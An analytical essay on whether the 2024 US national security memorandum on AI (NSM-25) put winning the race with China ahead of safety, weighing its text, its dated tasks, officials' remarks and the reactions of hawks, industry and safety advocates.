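# Did the 2024 US national security memorandum on AI put winning the AI race ahead of safety?

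## What the memorandum ordered and what the dispute is about

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024, was the first national security memorandum on artificial intelligence. In it, Biden instructed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to strengthen the American AI industry, use its products, and test the most advanced of them for danger. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). From the start, some readers saw Biden's memorandum as a plan to beat China to advanced AI, with safety language attached, while others saw it as the first formal charter for government safety testing of AI.

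### A direction to agencies

A national security memorandum is a written direction from the president to officials of the executive branch. The name varies by administration, as EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* explains. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives. Whatever the name, a directive has the same substantive legal effect as an executive order, and both stay in force through a change of administration until a president acts again, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*. Ending NSM-25 therefore did not require a vote in Congress.

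The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives orders to officials within the government. Biden addressed it to 26 of them, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and to no companies. Presidential orders affect private citizens indirectly, through changes in how officials implement the law, a point that the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* makes about executive orders. So a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic took on no duty when Biden signed the memorandum. The government could invite it to hand over a new model for testing, and the company could decline.

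Section 8 of the memorandum limited agencies to what existing law and the money Congress gave them allowed. It also ruled out any right enforceable in court, so nobody outside government could sue if an agency missed a deadline.

The timing was also a problem. The deadlines in the public text run from 30 to 540 days after signature, and Biden left office after 88. Only two fell within his term, one for a working group on buying AI and the other for a coordinating group of agencies' chief AI officers. The day after the signing, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in *Noteworthy* (2024), the Center for a New American Security's running commentary on the text, that every deadline past 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration choosing to take it up. The presidential election was less than two weeks away. Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) reported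 that the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order from which the memorandum came.

That order was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In section 4.8, Biden gave two senior aides 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum (Federal Register, 2023). The stated purpose was a coordinated approach to "managing AI's security risks". The memorandum had to give guidance on the continued adoption of AI for national security, including risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. It also had to order action against adversaries' use of AI.

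The 2023 order called for a memorandum on adoption, safeguards and foreign threats. The drafters added measures to speed up the private AI industry and a testing role for a civilian office in the Commerce Department. The order had dealt with skilled immigration and AI testing in other sections, and the drafters brought both subjects into national security policy. Each side in the later argument relies heavily on one of these additions.

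### Objectives and layout

Section 2 of the memorandum sets three objectives. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The government must harness powerful AI, "with appropriate safeguards", for national security. The government must also keep building a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally, with allies and partners.

Each objective both promotes AI and sets limits on it. The leadership objective covers foreign talent and the world's most sophisticated computing facilities, but also a duty to assess the risks of AI systems and help reduce them. Government use of AI must respect civil liberties and privacy. The passage on international governance defines American success by both the preeminence of US technology and US leadership in making effective global norms. People who disagree about the memorandum quote the same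 paragraph to support their opposing views.

The rest of the memorandum follows roughly from these objectives. Section 1 makes the case for acting. Section 3 covers AI developed in the United States. Its three parts deal with promoting the industry through visas, computing power and investment; protecting it from foreign spies; and managing safety risks, chiefly through voluntary testing of new models. Section 4 covers the government's own use of AI, with one part on buying and adopting it faster and another on controls, which are detailed in the Framework, a companion document the White House released the same day. Section 5 covers international norms. Section 6 sets up coordination among agencies and annual reports to the president. The last two sections contain definitions and legal provisos.

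There is also a classified annex. Section 1 describes its subject as sensitive national security issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and senior officials told Axios on the day of release that it deals primarily with adversary threats. Anyone who weighs the memorandum by its public wording is therefore weighing an incomplete document, and the missing part is probably heavier on foreign rivals than the rest. (Countering a rival's use of AI is a different thing from racing the rival to build it, so even this is weak evidence about priorities.)

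The memorandum mainly concerns frontier AI models, which section 7 defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. This focus shapes the dispute because the models the government most wanted to use were also the ones it most wanted to test. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, note in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the drafters mostly passed over the narrower systems of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition. The Framework covers those systems as well.

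### What "safety" means in the text

The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" recurs throughout, and section 7 pins down two of its three words.

The memorandum defines AI safety as the mechanisms by which people and organisations reduce the potential for AI to harm individuals and society, whether through malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents or unintended behaviour. The definition covers AI models, the systems that integrate them and the ways people use them. The memorandum defines AI security as practices that protect AI systems, including their training data and models, from cyber and physical attack, theft and damage. It does not define trustworthiness. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*, observe that this gives each agency leeway in deciding the minimum standard its systems must meet.

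The two defined terms, AI security and AI safety, are easy to confuse in practice. AI security includes stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. AI safety includes preventing a paying customer from using the model to plan an attack with a pathogen, and preventing the model from acting in ways its developer never intended. Protecting the weights from theft preserves an American lead but does nothing to prevent these other harms. A government could therefore spend a great deal on "safety and security" and have most of the money go to guarding its advantage.

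The word "safety" covers several different concerns. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, is chiefly worried about extreme, large-scale risks from powerful technology. In Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a collection of expert reactions, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lists other harms, from AI that helps decide whom agencies put under surveillance, stop at an airport, add to a watchlist or treat as a military target. Much of that would count as misapplication under section 7. To a commander, a safe system may be one that is reliable enough to field. A claim that Biden put safety second can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, and people in this dispute rarely say which they mean.

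### Two readings

On the competition reading, the memorandum treated safety as less important than keeping the United States ahead of China. The public text does not mention China, but section 1 includes a warning that a government too slow to adopt AI "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and CSIS judged that most of the document details how the United States intends to outcompete China. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, described it in the Just Security collection as more a call to action than a call for restraint. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, argued in the same collection that, despite the appeals to principle, the memorandum's plain purpose was to prepare bureaucracies to integrate AI into every military, intelligence and law-enforcement operation.

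This reading treats the safety passages as a means to winning the race, though they may still be sincere. Officials supplied some evidence for it. One told Axios that without clarity about what the rules allowed, agencies would experiment less and adopt less. If safeguards are justified because they help agencies move faster, a safeguard that slows them down loses its justification. The strongest version of the charge is therefore that the memorandum included safety only as far as it helped the United States compete.

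One reading of the memorandum emphasizes what it did for safety institutions. A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute", the testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until then the institute had only developed guidance and best practices, according to Colin Shea-Blymyer in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Biden now made the institute wholly or partly responsible for eight deliverables within a year, and its work included testing models itself. Caleb Withers, in the CNAS commentary, contrasted the many one-time reports in the 2023 order with the memorandum's instruction to set up an "enduring capability" for testing frontier models before release.

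A defender of this reading can accept everything said about rivals. Some dangerous capabilities are hard to test for without classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations, which the national security agencies hold. A testing office that works with those agencies and reports to the president through the national security adviser has a standing that a consumer protection office would lack. It is also more likely to survive under a later president who dislikes regulation, since that president may still want to know whether a new model can break into American networks. Talk of competition would then keep the safety work going. However, Shea-Blymyer found that the institute had too little funding and too few staff for the work Biden had assigned it.

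The two readings could both be true. One is about which aim ranked higher, and the other is about whether a particular institution gained a lasting place. A president could rank competition first and still found a testing body that lasts.

### Who took part

The participants also did not divide neatly between the readings. They approached the memorandum differently, as even their headlines show. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* is a report about rules, while Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, welcomed the memorandum because it showed that the administration took the threat of losing a race seriously.

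Safety advocates had mixed reactions. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute praised the stronger AI Safety Institute but cautioned against "a purely competitive approach" and called for compulsory requirements on developers. Bill Drexel of CNAS, who was among those who put the contest with China first, liked the measures on computing power and counterintelligence but thought the drafters talked too much about norms and did too little to build up AI in other countries. The technology industry's trade association ITI praised the AI Safety Institute's prominent role, as Parrish and colleagues report. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, another think tank, wrote in the Just Security collection that China would not respect American guardrails, so Washington should be careful not to restrict its own companies too much.

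Specialists in international law and civil liberties had complaints that neither reading captures well. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, wanted the United States to lead efforts toward binding treaties on military AI, whereas section 5 relies on voluntary norms. Toomey and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that agencies would police themselves in secret, a complaint that does not depend on competition with China. *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented the memorandum as a bid for dominance, which matches the competition reading but takes China's side.

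### What "ahead of safety" could mean

The charge that Biden put winning ahead of safety bundles together several questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is which aim comes first in the memorandum's wording and for the people who wrote it. The evidence is the order and emphasis of the text and what officials said when they presented it. This evidence is the easiest to collect and the easiest to overrate, because a president can praise safety or competition without acting on either.

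One question is which provisions carry duties, deadlines and powers, because an agency given a specific task and a date has an obligation that an agency merely encouraged to act does not. The type of document also creates an imbalance. In a memorandum to his own officials, a president can order the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but he can only ask a private developer to submit to tests.

The dispute is about whether winning the AI race or safety takes priority when the two conflict. Often they don't, because a reliable system is both safer and more useful. The hard cases arise when an agency wants a system that has not passed its checks, when testers find a danger in a model the government is eager to deploy, or when cooperating with a rival would reduce a shared risk but also shrink the lead. In such cases, a waiver clause may be better evidence of priorities than any statement of principle.

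The view that the memorandum built up safety institutions is largely a prediction that they would last. Events after the change of government in January 2025 tested that prediction in a way that a close reading of the text could not. The result still needs interpretation, because an office can keep its staff and budget while its purpose changes.

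## What the text and its authors say about priorities

Biden did not say in the memorandum's public text which aim should prevail when staying ahead of rivals conflicts with keeping AI safe. He came closest when he told agencies to write waiver rules that balance safeguards against the needs of the mission. Readers have to infer any ranking from how the drafters connected the two aims, what work they ordered, and how officials explained the memorandum then and later. Officials talked mostly about staying ahead, and they usually defended safety on the grounds that it would help the US do so. But the largest block of work with deadlines in the memorandum is safety testing and research.

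### How the text connects the two aims

The sentence that best supports the view that the memorandum put competition first is in section 1(f). The drafters wrote that the government must act with "responsible speed" both to use AI for national security and to ensure that American AI in general is safe, secure and trustworthy, and that if it fails, it "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". The warning therefore covers careless AI development at home as well as slow adoption, although the ending seems to be only about slow adoption when quoted alone.

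The drafters put safety on a level with adoption, but they treated both as means to an end. The only consequence they give in this sentence for neglecting safety is that a rival gains, and they don't mention people being harmed.

In the next sentence, the memorandum makes the reverse claim, that giving up the United States' technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". Together, the two sentences present safety and the US lead as protecting each other. A reader who accepts both claims never has to choose between the aims, which is presumably part of their appeal to a president. But either claim could be false in a particular case. For example, a test that delays a useful model by three months does nothing for the lead during that time.

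Section 3(a) is worded the same way. It gives "to preserve and expand United States advantages in AI" as the single purpose of promoting the industry, protecting it and managing its risks. Even the opening paragraph of section 3.3, on safety, ends by giving American leadership as a reason to build testing facilities. Read strictly, these passages make safety work a means of keeping the US lead. But purpose clauses are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because Biden was writing to officials with very different jobs, and national advantage was probably the one reason all of them would accept.

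Other passages give reasons for safety that are separate from the AI race. In section 1(c), the memorandum warns that misuse of AI could weaken democratic institutions and make human rights abuses easier, and that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" where systems lack protections. American systems could cause these harms as easily as foreign ones.

Section 1(f) treats a rival's gain as the outcome to avoid, but section 2(c) measures American success by both technology and global norms. By that standard, the United States could have the best AI in the world and still fail. No other sentence in the text is as hard to fit into a pure race reading. Even so, the drafters chose to measure American leadership in making norms, which is also a way of being ahead, rather than how much safer the norms make anyone.

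In the Just Security collection, Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix counted terms in the memorandum. He found "safety" 45 times, "human rights" 22, "privacy" 20, "civil liberties" 18, and "civil rights" and "democratic values" 16 each. One string of five terms, running from human rights to safety, appears seven times, which he considered almost boilerplate. He argued that this repetition could make a reader forget that the document is for building AI into security work, which he took to include better surveillance and more lethal weapons.

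Hendrix is right that repeating a word doesn't make it a priority, but repetition doesn't show that the drafters were insincere either. The text mentions safety 45 times by his count and "competitors" six times, which doesn't mean the drafters cared seven times as much about safety as about rivals. His count also combines stock phrases with direct orders to test models for dangerous abilities. The safety language is decorative if it doesn't require any official to act, and readers can check whether it does.

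### Counting the dated tasks

One way to check the memorandum's priorities is to sort by subject every task that officials had to carry out within a set number of days of the signing. We count 30 such tasks and sort them below under the memorandum's own headings, to leave as little as possible to judgement. We count a recurring report once. We exclude a rule that agencies pass test results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, because that deadline runs from the test, not the signing.

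| Purpose | Part of the memorandum | Dated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting the AI industry | 3.1 | 4 |
| Protecting it from foreign intelligence | 3.2 | 2 |
| Safety testing and research | 3.3 | 13 |
| Government adoption of AI | 4.1 | 4 |
| Safeguards on government use | 4.2 | 2 |
| International norms | 5 | 1 |
| Coordination and reporting | 6 | 4 |

The safety testing and research part has more than twice as many dated tasks as the two industry parts combined. A sceptic could count industry, adoption and all four coordination tasks as competition, but that makes only 14 tasks, against 16 for safety, safeguards and norms. The sceptic could also move one of the two safeguard tasks, which is really about protecting government AI from cyber attack, or AI security in the memorandum's terms. That would make 15 each. But it is unfair to count all the coordination tasks as competition, because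 the agencies' reports to the president had to cover their safety work too.

The number of safety tasks depends on how finely the drafters divided the work. Three of the 13 cover the Energy Department's programme for testing models on nuclear and radiological knowledge, which must build the capability, run the first evaluations, and report every year. If the drafters had combined these into a single order, the count would be 11. A new testing office also needs more written instructions than the Pentagon needs to buy software, so some of the 13 may be there because the work was new.

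The bigger problem with counting deadlines is that they suit tasks that can be finished, and much of the push to speed up American AI took the form of standing orders with no date. The Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security had to use every available legal authority to bring in foreign experts. The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. Five parts of the government had to use their existing powers to invest in AI and encourage private investment. In section 3.1, five tasks have no date and four do. Five of the six dated tasks for industry end in an analysis, a list, a set of recommendations or a meeting, so the count misses most of the push. Section 3.3, on safety, also has undated orders, including one to build a lasting capability for testing models before release, so the count leaves out work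 on both sides.

The count of tasks also doesn't measure money. The memorandum has no budget, and the table gives a talent survey the same weight as a programme that needs secure laboratories. The count doesn't show how binding the tasks are either, since the most important safety tests needed a company's consent. The 30 tasks are only those in the public text. Section 6 tells agencies to report on tasks in the classified annex, so there are some there too, and most of them concern adversaries if officials described the annex correctly.

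The count rules out the simplest version of Hendrix's charge, that the safety language was only rhetoric, because that language required several agencies to do a good deal of work. The count doesn't show whether the drafters wanted that work for its own sake or for the sake of the US lead in AI.

### What officials said at the launch

The day before the release, two senior officials briefed reporters anonymously. According to the White House transcript, the first official mentioned China in opening remarks, though China is not named in the public text. The official said the country risked "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China" if agencies failed to adopt American AI. The official added that speeding up adoption was "particularly imperative" because China saw the same military and intelligence opportunities.

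A year after the 2023 order, the same official said Biden had used it to request the memorandum in order to maintain the American edge over rivals while also building effective safeguards. The stated purpose in section 4.8 of the order, though, was managing AI's security risks. One sentence in a press briefing is weak evidence, but it does show which goal officials wanted reporters to hear about first.

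A reporter then asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. The official answered that work with Congress was continuing, and that the memorandum was mainly about what the government itself would promise. Making those promises mattered "not just for its own sake" but also because it would speed up development and adoption. This is evidence against the view that officials saw safety purely as a tool, since the official said responsible use had value in itself as well as a competitive benefit.

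Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum the next morning at the National Defense University in Washington, to military and intelligence professionals whom he expected to carry it out. He told them that AI differed from earlier technologies in three ways: it was moving faster, people knew less about where it would go, and private companies were leading it. The bad news, he said, was that the American lead was not guaranteed, and the United States had to put AI to use in national security faster than its rivals did. He warned that a country with the best models could still lose to one that deployed its own sooner.

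The race in this speech is therefore mostly a race to use AI. Sullivan more or less took it for granted that American companies would build the best models if they had enough talent, chips and electricity. He worried instead about the government's slowness in using those models.

Safe and responsible development came next, and Sullivan called it "the backbone of our strategy" and "profoundly in our self-interest". He argued that the United States couldn't lead the world in AI if people didn't trust American systems, and that safeguards would make agencies move faster, because officials are slower to try a system if they doubt it is reliable. His example was the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

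The railway argument works well for safety measures that give an officer good grounds to trust a system, because the officer will then use it sooner. It works less well for a test of whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Passing that test doesn't make the chatbot any better at planning supply routes, and failing it delays the release. Sullivan defended tests before release mainly as a way to build public trust, which is a slower and less certain benefit. He was more candid earlier in the speech, when he described a "healthy tension" between extending the lead that American companies provide and making sure that markets are fair, rights are protected and AI systems are safe. His description implies that safety doesn't always help the country move faster.

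The speech reveals less about Sullivan's own priorities than it seems to. An adviser who had to persuade a hall of officers to accept safeguards would probably have argued as he did, whether he cared about safety for its own sake or only when it helped. Sullivan did clearly ask the audience to adopt the technology and "do it fast", and he finished by promising that together they would "win the competition for the 21st century".

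Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, objected to the speech's closing line, which has no counterpart in the memorandum's public text. In the Just Security collection, she called the speech just as revealing as the memorandum and quoted the line to support her "call to action" reading. She argued that talk of winning would not help build bridges to China and the rest of the world, and so would make global AI governance harder to achieve. She also thought it left little room for humility. More than a decade earlier, she recalled, American officials had said in another speech at the same university that they believed they could master new technologies without giving up their values.

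Rosen's objection applies even if Sullivan privately wanted global norms as much as he wanted the lead. Announcing an intention to win could still make the norms harder to get, because other governments would see each American proposal as a move in the contest. The two measures of success in section 2(c) would then conflict. Sullivan didn't address this possibility, although he did describe the administration's first talks with China on AI risk.

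### What they said afterwards

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI from June 2023 to January 2025, answered the charge at a public event in Washington on 9 December 2024, according to the transcript in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Gregory Allen told him that an earlier panellist thought the memorandum read as if it came from a different administration than the 2023 order. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both and that the two were consistent. He said that people who saw a conflict disagreed with him about how safety affects speed. He believed that "you can go faster when you go safer", and his first example was again the railways. He described the memorandum as probably the clearest statement of how the administration hoped to accelerate AI, keep American leadership and use the technology to protect the country.

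Buchanan had a reason to talk this way. His side had lost the election a month before, and he had 42 days left in office. He told Allen that he expected far more continuity than change, and he stressed that the AI Safety Institute was voluntary and regulated nobody. Anyone hoping that the next administration would keep the institute would naturally have presented it as a help to industry. Buchanan and Sullivan both used the railway example, but they had worked on the policy together and were probably using the same talking points, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

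Buchanan's account of the main message is harder to attribute to his audience. He said the memorandum states, "more than anything else", that the government is facing a revolutionary technology that the Pentagon didn't fund. Public funding for nuclear power, space and the early internet had given officials an understanding of those technologies and some power to shape them, but they had much less of either with AI. Hendrix, who was far less sympathetic, had noticed the same thing, writing that the government appeared to see itself as a facilitator, a coordinator and a customer, and not as the party in control. Agreement on this between a critic and one of the responsible officials deserves some weight. On their account, much of the memorandum's urgency came from the gap between Washington and American AI companies, and China made that gap dangerous.

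On the other side, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* reported on 18 January 2025, two days before Biden left office, that every background conversation its writers had held with his senior team "came back to China". The officials talked about their worries over ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private, according to the column, each move was meant to stop China from beating the US in AI. The column paraphrased their position as "Nothing else matters".

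The word "basically" signals that this is the columnists' summary of what several unnamed people told them, and no official is on record as having said it. Readers can't tell how many officials took part, when they spoke or what question they were answering. The column doesn't mention the memorandum. Its example is the restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, whose whole purpose was to compete with China. Still, people speaking privately have less reason to repeat the public line, so the column is decent evidence that China dominated the way senior officials talked about AI policy, though poor evidence of what they would have done about a dangerous test result.

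In the same column, however, Sullivan said on the record that he believed the country could seize the opportunities of AI, but only by managing the "downside risks". He listed the spread of extremely powerful weapons among the possible results of failure. He also recounted that Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who was by then involved in Trump's transition, had urged him to think about getting the rest of the world to run on American AI. Sullivan called this a fair point, and described thinking about downside risk as his job. Andreessen had said publicly that his talks with the Biden administration were "absolutely horrifying", because he feared that officials would strangle AI start-ups and leave power with a few large companies. Private conversations had left the columnists thinking that only China mattered but left Andreessen afraid of too much control, so neither impression can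 be complete.

Buchanan's later remarks are also mixed. In June 2025 he told Legal Tech News, in *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025), that AI had national security uses "that I want the United States to have before China does, full stop". This states the competitive aim plainly, but it is compatible with wanting those uses tested first. ChinaTalk's summary of its interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025) says that American leadership in computing power provides "time, not safety". If that is a fair summary of his position, Buchanan didn't think that being ahead would by itself make AI safe. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the Biden team had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after its time in office. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human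 abilities.) That fits the memorandum's many orders to set up offices, tests and reports, though it is also a convenient way to describe a policy his team had no time to carry out.

Sullivan has given the longest accounts of his thinking, and they suggest that the memorandum did not mark a turn from safety to competition. Competition was part of the policy from early on, and the memorandum made it more visible. In a speech in September 2022, two years before Biden signed the memorandum, Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. He explained the phrase to The Wire China in March 2026. The administration already believed that AI would change almost everything and that computing power was the key to it, so a large lead in computing power would help to keep a lead in AI, above all for national security. It no longer thought that staying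 one generation of chips ahead was enough. The speech came before both ChatGPT and the 2023 order. Sullivan's later explanation may make the policy look neater than it was at the time, but the phrase is on record from 2022.

Jake Sullivan summed up the memorandum in a summer 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that America led in building the most advanced AI but lagged in using it for national security, and that the agencies had to move faster. He didn't mention the AI Safety Institute or the tests. The interviewer had asked about the state of understanding in Washington, which made adoption a natural topic. Still, people asked about a long document tend to mention what they think it was for, and Sullivan mentioned adoption.

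Sullivan called the wider policy "managed competition". He assumed that neither the United States nor China would defeat the other and that they would have to live side by side. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the two countries would "compete like hell", with enough guardrails to keep the contest from turning into conflict. The guardrails he meant were arrangements between governments, such as open lines of communication, to prevent a war. Even if they worked, the competition could still produce a model that helps a terrorist. Sullivan dealt with AI risk separately, partly through talks with Beijing and partly through a list of dangers at home, from cyber attacks and biological threats to lost jobs and misinformation. He said he took the possibility of AI escaping human control seriously but felt less equipped to answer it, so he put more effort into the nearer problems.

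Sullivan said clearly that he wanted the United States to win the race to very powerful AI, but he was less clear about what he would give up for safety. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether a stable relationship would require both countries to renounce the pursuit of strategic dominance, Sullivan warned that his answer would sound "a little bit evasive". He said that some uncertainty was better for now than an explicit declaration either way.

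## Measures to speed up and protect American AI, and how hawks and industry received them

In the memorandum, Biden told officials to speed up visas, permits, investment and government purchasing, and to protect AI developers from foreign spies. He asked American AI companies for almost nothing in return for this help, and only the purchasing measures include safety checks on the AI itself. This is good evidence that the memorandum put winning the race ahead of safety. But much of the help consisted of meetings, studies and coordination, and China hawks, who put the contest with China first, mostly thought it fell short.

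### Who had to do what

| Measure | Who had to act | Deadline | Condition on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas for AI experts | State, Defense and Homeland Security; the national security adviser | Standing order; one meeting within 90 days | Vetting of the applicants |
| Permits for data centres and power | White House chief of staff's office, with the Energy Department | None | Consistency with US climate goals |
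| Public investment | State, Defense, Energy, Commerce and the intelligence agencies | None | Existing law |
| Counter-intelligence | National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence's office | 90 and 180 days | Existing law |
| Purchasing | The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office | 30 and 210 days | Safety metrics and checks |

The memorandum makes bringing in foreign AI experts a national security priority. At the 90-day meeting, agencies were to look for ways to process visa applications faster, including narrowing the criteria that trigger an extra security review. Agencies still had to vet each applicant, which may keep out spies but does not affect whether the systems an admitted expert builds are safe. In the CNAS commentary, Constanza Vidal Bustamante noted that the memorandum does not define "appropriate vetting". She also expected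 opposition from both parties, because the memorandum gives specific orders about foreign workers but mentions training Americans only in passing. Her colleague Paul Scharre had no such reservations and called the barriers to skilled immigration the country's "biggest own-goal" in the AI competition.

Sullivan said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that the United States had to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years or risk falling behind. The country's generating capacity was then about 1,250 gigawatts, according to CSIS. Yet Biden only told his chief of staff's office to "coordinate" faster permits. Allen and Goldston read "coordinate" as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments held most of the relevant powers. Janet Egan of CNAS thought slow permits and scarce power had already pushed investment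 towards data centres abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and she feared that companies would train more of their advanced models there.

The investment order came with no new money. Sullivan complained in the same speech that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen, and that Congress had still not funded the science half of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year. Biden also told the National Science Foundation to keep distributing computing time and data to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through a pilot programme called the National AI Research Resource, so the memorandum's measures on computing power were not all for large companies.

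The memorandum's counter-intelligence measures gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities, so that spy agencies would pay more attention to threats against AI and chip companies, and 180 days to list the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt the AI supply chain. Sullivan promised more staff and money for this work, and said agencies would give developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. Companies had reason to want these warnings, since criminals had broken into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 and taken design information and the login details of more than 71,000 employees, according to CSIS. The public text doesn't require companies to meet any security standard in exchange for the warnings. Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, backed the memorandum in a statement quoted by Roll Call, but said the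 administration should work with Congress on a clearer strategy for engaging companies on threats to AI systems.

Purchasing is the partial exception. A working group had 210 days to recommend changes to the federal purchasing rules, meant to speed up buying and help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The group also had to propose objective measures of safety and keep "appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks". So a company that wanted to sell to the Pentagon might eventually have had to show that its product was safe. But the council in charge of the rules only had to consider the recommendations, which were due in May 2025, four months after Biden left office. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, doubted that agencies would manage the reform. He asked why, if they could fix purchasing for AI, they had not already fixed it for cybersecurity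 or cloud computing.

Some of these benefits would be hard to tie to safety. It would make little sense to refuse a researcher a visa because her future employer had skipped a test. But when sharing threat warnings and directing public investment, officials could have favoured developers who submitted their models for testing. The public text contains no instruction to do this, although the president could not order companies to take tests and might have used these benefits as leverage instead.

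### Not competitive enough

Bill Drexel of CNAS welcomed the help for American industry but wanted Washington to do more to build up AI abroad. He wrote in the Just Security collection that China was presenting itself as the leader of AI growth in developing economies and was building skills, infrastructure and systems in places that others overlooked. He thought this could end up winning China more influence over norms and standards.

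Roll Call quoted Castro making much the same point about Africa, where China was stepping up its investment. He asked what the United States was "actually doing to bring them to our side". Ruby Scanlon, another CNAS researcher, agreed that China could undercut American companies on price and leave poorer countries under its influence. But she wanted Washington to begin by promoting strong governance standards, and to back them with training and better products. Geoffrey Gertz, also at CNAS, warned that American limits on which countries could import advanced chips had made several governments fear dependence on the United States and had encouraged them to build their own AI. The memorandum was only part of the plan, as Sullivan's launch speech also previewed a separate policy on spreading AI abroad.

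Castro's main objection was that American regulators were one of the biggest threats to American leadership in AI, because they were trying to break up large technology companies and were investigating AI chipmakers. He argued that this would help China pull ahead and that the administration had "its head in the sand". The memorandum, by contrast, evidently treats rivalry among American companies as one source of the national lead. It puts "competition" in the heading of section 3.1 alongside progress and innovation, and tells agencies to promote it among companies when choosing contractors. Castro's argument also suits the largest companies very well. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, and he offered none that antitrust cases had slowed any AI project.

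Castro judged the actions under the first objective, including the AI Safety Institute's tests, to be the strongest in the memorandum. He thought the part on international governance was the weakest. He argued that European allies were writing stricter rules that could hurt American companies, and that American proclamations were unlikely to sway China.

Scharre argued for faster adoption. If the best American labs were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, and the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, he said, then the American lead "doesn't amount to much". His figures are rough and date from October 2024, but his reasoning doesn't depend on them, because an army gets no advantage from a model it isn't using. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the CNAS technology programme, wanted a permanent capability for comparing American and foreign technology,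 because the government often discovered too late that it had fallen behind. He also warned that measures to promote the industry usually need Congress, which makes them harder than restrictions on China.

So the people who cared most about the race did not think Biden had done all he could to win it. This is only weak evidence against the competition reading, since advocates nearly always ask for more. Their specific requests are more telling, because building AI in Africa, dropping antitrust cases, admitting more engineers and buying software faster would not have reduced safety testing. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute came closest to asking for less testing. He noted in the Just Security collection that much of the work on guardrails and evaluation would fall to a civilian body in the Commerce Department. He accepted that this work had a role but wanted it balanced against the need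 to innovate.

### The bet on frontier models

Two of these analysts also doubted that the memorandum backed the right technology. The "fundamental premise" of the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) is that advances at the frontier of AI will soon matter greatly for national security. Drexel replied that it was uncertain how much frontier models would benefit defence, and that some critics attributed the enthusiasm for them to hype. He wrote that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with such models, and that the memorandum did little to support further progress on those uses.

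In the CSET reactions, Sam Bresnick said he could see how a frontier model might help with military decisions and logistics, but those uses had "largely yet to be proven". Smaller models that run on a drone or other hardware already had many applications, he said, but the memorandum left them out. He still thought the administration was right to worry about China. The Chinese army makes decisions centrally and may be slow to make them in battle, and some Chinese experts believe AI could compensate for this weakness.

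If Drexel and Bresnick were right, the models with the least certain military value were also the ones that officials most wanted to test for whether they could help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. Speeding up their development could have added to the danger without adding much to defence, though neither of them spelled this out. I would not give this much weight, because private money was driving the development of frontier models, and a few faster permits and government contracts were unlikely to change the pace much.

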